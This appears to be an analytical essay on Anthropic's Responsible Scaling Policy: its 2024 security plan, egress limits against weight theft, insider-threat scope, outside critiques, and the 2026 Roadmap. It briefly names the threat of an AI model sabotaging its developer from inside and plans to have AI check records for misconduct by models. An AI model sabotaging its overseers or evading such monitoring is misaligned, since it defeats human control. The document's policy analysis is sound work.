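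In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that implementing the ASL-3 standard "did prove feasible" and said it had been improving the safeguards since. Anthropic also kept these controls when it rewrote the policy that month. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic commits to keeping at least ASL-3 protections, including security controls, at its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

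### Limits on outgoing data

The October 2024 plan does not include egress bandwidth controls, the measure that Anthropic put first in May 2025. These controls limit how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold the model weights. Anthropic calls them more unusual and experimental than its other controls, most of which follow common practice.

They work because the weights are enormous compared with what a model normally sends out. The time needed to copy a file of $S$ bytes over a connection that carries $r$ bits per second is

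$$t = \frac{8S}{r}$$

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte ($10^{12}$ bytes) and an ordinary reply takes up 10 kilobytes, so the weights are as large as 100 million replies. A thief could copy the weights in about 13 minutes over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second. With a limit of 100 megabits per second, the copy would take at least 22 hours.

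Customer replies use part of that capacity. If they take up 80 of the 100 megabits per second, a thief staying under the limit has only 20 left, and the copy takes about 4.6 days. A single reply sent at 20 megabits per second would still take only four thousandths of a second. The limit therefore hardly affects legitimate users, but it gives defenders days to notice a steady extra flow and cut it off.

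The advantage shrinks if the thief can make the file smaller. Storing each number less precisely might reduce the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, and copying them would then take about 28 hours. Taking different parts from several data centres at once would shorten this further. The limits also don't prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a storage drive.

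Anthropic described the controls as preliminary. It expected the limits on outbound data to become low enough over time to make undetected theft of the model weights very difficult, even for an attacker who had deeply compromised its systems. It said the work had forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which had already helped it to detect attacks. It also saw the limits as a step towards keeping the weights on networks with no outside connection, if that ever became necessary.

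It is unclear why the plan omits the measure. Anthropic may have thought of it after October 2024, or may have left it out on purpose, since the company had said it was withholding sensitive details.

### The change to the insider rules

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet. In version 2.0 of the RSP, Anthropic had promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a government. In version 2.2, it promised protection only against "basic" insider risk and excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a government.

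"Sophisticated" and "basic" describe an insider's access, not their skill. An insider is sophisticated if they have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. All other insiders are basic, so a talented hacker in the accounts department would be a basic insider.

The change fits poorly with the plan, which included an insider threat programme, compartments to limit what any employee could reach, simulated insider attacks and, most importantly, multi-party approval. This approval applies to people who request temporary access to the weights, who are sophisticated insiders under the new definition. Anthropic was therefore reporting a control that restrains them just after it had stopped requiring itself to be secure against them. The control is still useful under the narrower standard because outside attackers remain in scope, including a criminal gang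 that hijacks an engineer's account.

Anthropic called the revision minor and gave a reason for each relevant threshold. For CBRN weapons, it worries about large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards. It thinks a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause that than theft, so the few employees who could steal the weights add little risk. For models that can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, it worries mainly about the AI sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

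The argument about weapons is reasonable but incomplete. It is based on the number of potential thieves, but a single thief could publish the weights for everyone. Anthropic can't patch a copy on someone else's computer the way it can patch a jailbreak. However, a thief might well prefer to sell the weights privately, and a lone amateur would struggle to pay for the hardware to run them.

The argument about AI research is harder to accept, because a competitor or hostile government could use a stolen model to speed up its own research even if the model never sabotaged anyone. In version 2.0, Anthropic had itself expected that models at its AI research threshold would need protection against theft by states, especially if those models dramatically accelerated progress.

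Critics also objected to the timing. Anthropic has to meet the security standard, or take equivalent interim measures, once it decides that it can't rule out the need for ASL-3. If its controls already met the old standard, it is hard to see why it needed a weaker one a week before the launch. If they didn't, it may have been out of compliance until the change on May 14. The explanation could be innocent, since Anthropic might have relied on temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or might have made its decision about Claude Opus 4 only after the change. Its published reasons for the change don't show which of these happened.

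A later dispute depended heavily on the meaning of "insider". Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company was probably breaking its policy by running Claude in Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. The standard requires protection against corporate espionage teams. He reasoned that such a team at one of those companies, with an executive's support, would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines holding the weights and could extract them without too much difficulty. He thought Anthropic's choice contradicted the policy but was not especially reckless. He estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

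Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment without exceptions. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic had also required partners to have equivalent controls, including multi-party code review and protection against insiders. But according to Habryka, Clinton also told him that the May 14 change answered Habryka's concern. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, made the same point publicly. In his reading, insiders also include people with authorised access at a cloud company, so the threat Habryka described is out of scope. He added that at this level of capability he was mainly worried about individuals and small terrorist groups.

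Habryka said the 5 to 15 people he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, while readers would have expected it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights.

The text of version 2.2 supports Habryka on this point. The footnote defining the two kinds of insider is attached to the words "internal employees", and a separate criterion covers partners' environments. The footnote also refers to access to *systems that process* the weights, which is broader than authorised access to the weights themselves. Karnofsky later acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights and that, even after asking around, he did not know why the policy used the broader wording. He said he would push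 for the next version to clarify or revise the passage, and that the episode had made him more doubtful about putting so much specific detail in the RSP.

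## Outside critiques and the replies to them

Few outsiders seem to have commented on the October 2024 plan. Most critics wrote about version 2.0 of the policy, which came out the same day. One exception was Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, he praised Anthropic for publishing the plan, arguing that a company that won't commit to specific safeguards should at least share what it intends to build. He thought the planned safeguards "tentatively look good". The plan was easy to overlook, and one commenter under his post admitted forgetting about the page it was on.

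Stein-Perlman was less happy with the policy. He accepted that it is hard to work out in advance which safeguards are right and how to verify them. But Anthropic had dropped various specifics from the binding text, and at first he found the new security standard too vague, closer to a discussion of security themes than to a promise to take particular measures once a model reached a particular ability.

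### The LeCun test

Stein-Perlman judged the policy by the "LeCun test", which comes from *The Checklist* (2024), an essay by Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic. The test is named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for dismissing warnings of catastrophe. Anthropic's policy passes if another developer could adopt it, put someone in charge of it who thinks such warnings are nonsense, and the policy would still keep that developer's models safe.

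In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would "routinely" check whether six months had passed since its last full assessment of a model, and carry out a new one if so. An Anthropic employee read this as a promise of a full assessment at least every six months. Stein-Perlman pointed out that a company checking every two months could check after five and a half months, find no assessment due, and not check again until seven and a half. He didn't expect Anthropic to do this, but a company trying to avoid the commitment could.

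The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Version 1.0 would have required a sceptic in charge to keep a model's inputs and outputs for 30 days or openly break the rule. Under version 2.0, the sceptic could keep them for one day and argue that this was enough. The October 2024 plan wouldn't prevent this, since the sceptic could ignore all of it without breaking a promise.

### Whether the first version was firmer

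SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, criticised version 2.0 more harshly. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argued that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with descriptions of what it hoped to achieve, and was in effect asking the public to trust it. He had expected the policy to become more specific as the company gained experience. He also worried that competition would tempt Anthropic to use its added discretion to favour scaling.

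His main example was that in version 1.0, a model reached ASL-3 if it passed 50% of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving on its own, while version 2.0's threshold for AI research has no test score. The comparison is uneven because these are different abilities. Anthropic had reduced self-replication to a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but doesn't automatically require them.

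A commenter in the thread under Stein-Perlman's post agreed that the AI research threshold was much higher and the deployment standard somewhat weaker. The commenter did not think the security standard was weaker, because both versions were quite vague, and saw little change in the CBRN weapons threshold. The commenter also doubted that version 1.0 had been as precise as Papadatos suggested, since another passage presented the listed tasks as examples.

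Another commenter read the 50% figure in version 1.0 as applying to a whole class of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, from which Anthropic had picked five. A model that could pass exactly half of all such tasks would pass two or fewer of those five about half the time, assuming independent results. A score of two out of five would therefore be weak evidence of whether a model was above or below the 50% threshold.

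The claim that Anthropic removed detail is better supported for safeguards, since Anthropic had moved many of its security measures into the plan. But version 2.0 stated more precisely what those measures had to achieve. One commenter noted that Anthropic now specified which groups it had to defend against, instead of referring to "non-state actors", and said more about how it would model threats and validate its defences. The commenter found the new version less vague on the most important points, but thought it still failed the LeCun test because its guidance on auditing was too imprecise.

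Stein-Perlman then changed his mind and decided it was better to commit to outcomes than to firmly promise specific safeguards. He still wished such promises were the best approach, but nobody knew which safeguards would matter most, so a company committed to a fixed list would waste effort on the wrong ones. He added that strong commitments to outcomes require outside auditing.

This position is reasonable, and the limits on outgoing data, which were not in the plan, give it some support. A fixed list wouldn't have prevented Anthropic from adding them, but it could have made staff work on less useful controls first. Precise outcomes also leave some questions open, such as who counts as an insider, which Anthropic and Habryka later disputed.

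### Who decides whether the safeguards are enough

If Anthropic promises only an outcome, it matters who judges whether the company has achieved it. In October 2024 the judges were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer who had just become Responsible Scaling Officer. Stein-Perlman thought this procedure was inadequate for a policy that relied so heavily on procedure. Another commenter asked why the decision did not belong to the Board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which are more independent, and guessed that Anthropic thought the Trust would be too slow or know too little. The same commenter proposed giving the officer a single three-year term during which the company could not dismiss them.

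A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to a copy of the company's announcement titled *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, wrote that "practically nothing is predefined", including the evaluations, the safeguards and the response to bad results. The commenter argued that everything depended on the personal judgment of Kaplan and Amodei, and that Amodei, as chief executive, had a huge incentive to release models.

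Someone replied that the first version hadn't fully specified its evaluations either. Under the new version, staff have to write a report arguing that a model is safely below a threshold, or that the ASL-3 safeguards are good enough, before the two executives decide. On this reading, the executives can reject the argument but cannot simply declare a model safe. The same person did object that Anthropic could rely on interim measures more or less indefinitely, since it had not said what would happen if the full ASL-3 standard proved impossible to implement.

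The first commenter apologised for reading too quickly and withdrew the claims that the old policy had required evaluations fixed in advance and that the chief executive could decide everything alone. The commenter maintained the rest of the complaint, which was that the stated trigger in the first version was at least a test result, whereas now it was an internal process that outsiders couldn't see. They conceded that the old policy had probably also come down to Anthropic "crudely eyeballing the risk", but were disappointed to see this written into the new one.

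The point about reports is correct but only somewhat reassuring, because the reports' writers work for the people who approve them. The original charge about safeguards was partly true. The commenter did not mention that the October 2024 plan described dozens of measures, but Anthropic had not promised any of them.

### Could anyone have audited Anthropic?

Stein-Perlman proposed strong third-party auditing as a remedy. An Anthropic employee replied in the thread that no organisation he knew of could do it. He cited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, which had denied having such a role. Anthropic had committed to asking outside experts for feedback and was funding new evaluators, but he considered an audit a "fabricated option" for the time being.

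The reply to this was that METR itself blamed its working conditions. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and without enough access for a proper evaluation. Anthropic could give METR better access before a release and let it publish its findings. An audit could also cover security as well as a model's abilities.

A commenter from METR agreed with part of each side. The commenter said that METR was short of staff and couldn't promise thorough evaluations for every large company at short notice. It also didn't want the public to believe that it was supervising companies when it wasn't. But the commenter said that companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's limited capacity or expertise, especially for less demanding work such as going through a checklist of good practice, commenting on a draft policy or placing a METR employee inside the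 company to observe. The commenter wrote that it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that Anthropic wanted more outside oversight but couldn't find anyone useful.

METR's reply is convincing because METR is the organisation Anthropic's employee had cited, and because it names steps that would have taken Anthropic little effort. The employee's argument is stronger for a full audit of whether a model is dangerous, since that science was new, than for security, where auditing firms already existed. Outside auditors later examined the design of the ASL-3 controls, but Anthropic did not publish their findings, so this did little to answer critics who wanted someone outside the company to judge the result.

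### Assessments after the launch

No outside assessment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the October 2024 plan, item by item, with the safeguards Anthropic delivered. The larger studies examine companies' policies instead. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), a SaferAI team that includes Papadatos, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. In ratings SaferAI released earlier in 2025, Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, but SaferAI still classed its risk management as "weak" and scored it lower than in the previous round.

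Part of the reason for the gap may be that a reviewer looking for broken commitments would find none in a non-binding plan.

The plan set a standard for disclosure that Anthropic failed to meet for the next level of security. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* notes that Anthropic was the only company claiming it would protect its models against theft by states, but argues that this claim was not much better than "trust us" without more of a plan.

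### The dispute returns with the 2026 Roadmap

In February 2026, Anthropic extended its use of non-binding plans. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry, and puts many of the company's intentions in the Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal is to develop a method of red-teaming Anthropic's systems that outperforms the hundreds of people in its bug bounty. Others are to start "moonshot" research projects on security, and to keep central records of important AI development work and have AI search them for signs of misconduct by people or models.

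Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. First, it was very hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous either. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the highest security levels, and RAND had described the top one as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to satisfy, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

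Holden Karnofsky, who led the work at Anthropic on version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, expected some readers to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He said the company had always been able to revise its policy, but accepted that it had let people think it was binding itself. One commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought Anthropic was right to announce the change openly, but argued that it had still broken promises people had relied on. That criticism does not apply to the October 2024 plan, which was non-binding.

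Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, giving their own views in an analysis published by GovAI, disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They argue that it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to leave in place a promise it won't honour. They also warn that if crossing a binding threshold forces a company to pause or adopt very costly safeguards, the company has a reason to deny having crossed it. Anthropic still activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 while uncertain whether the model required it, but ASL-3 was affordable, and the temptation to deny crossing a threshold would be greater at higher levels.

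The Roadmap improves on the 2024 plan in some ways. It comes with public progress reports and covers more topics, including alignment and public policy. Williams and Freund think it makes the company's intentions easier to assess than the old policy did, since Anthropic had never clearly defined ASL-4 or explained in any detail how it would get there.

The 2024 plan rested on a binding standard, and Anthropic still has one for its existing ASL-3 protections. But security against state-level thieves is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic says missing a Roadmap goal would "reflect poorly" on the company. At its threshold for automated AI research, it commits to pursuing the relevant goals, but not to reaching them.

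Anthropic says that its earlier policy drove it to build better safeguards, such as the classifiers, and that it wants the Roadmap to have the same effect. But the classifiers helped meet a requirement for releasing a model. A public target may also motivate people, though there is less evidence that it will when the target conflicts with a launch.

The older promise was also weaker than it sounded, because a footnote to version 2.0 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent protections. Stein-Perlman noticed this in October 2024 and thought the idea was fine, but he wanted Anthropic to state the consequences more bluntly, for example by publishing how many deaths a year it expected to cause.

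Outside review remains limited under version 3.0. Anthropic must publish regular Risk Reports on its models but must submit them to independent reviewers only in certain cases, and it says its current models don't yet require independent review. Williams and Freund object that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic kept both the Roadmap and the section on external review in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026.

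Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could at least commit to a minimum number of staff or amount of money for the Roadmap's goals. The closest thing to such a commitment in the 2024 policy was its estimate of the share of employees needed for security. Stein-Perlman observed at the time that this estimate implied no increase on the 8% or so that Anthropic had reported in May 2024. A year later, Anthropic reported a lower share, 5.2%. The company may have grown faster than its security team, or it may have counted differently.
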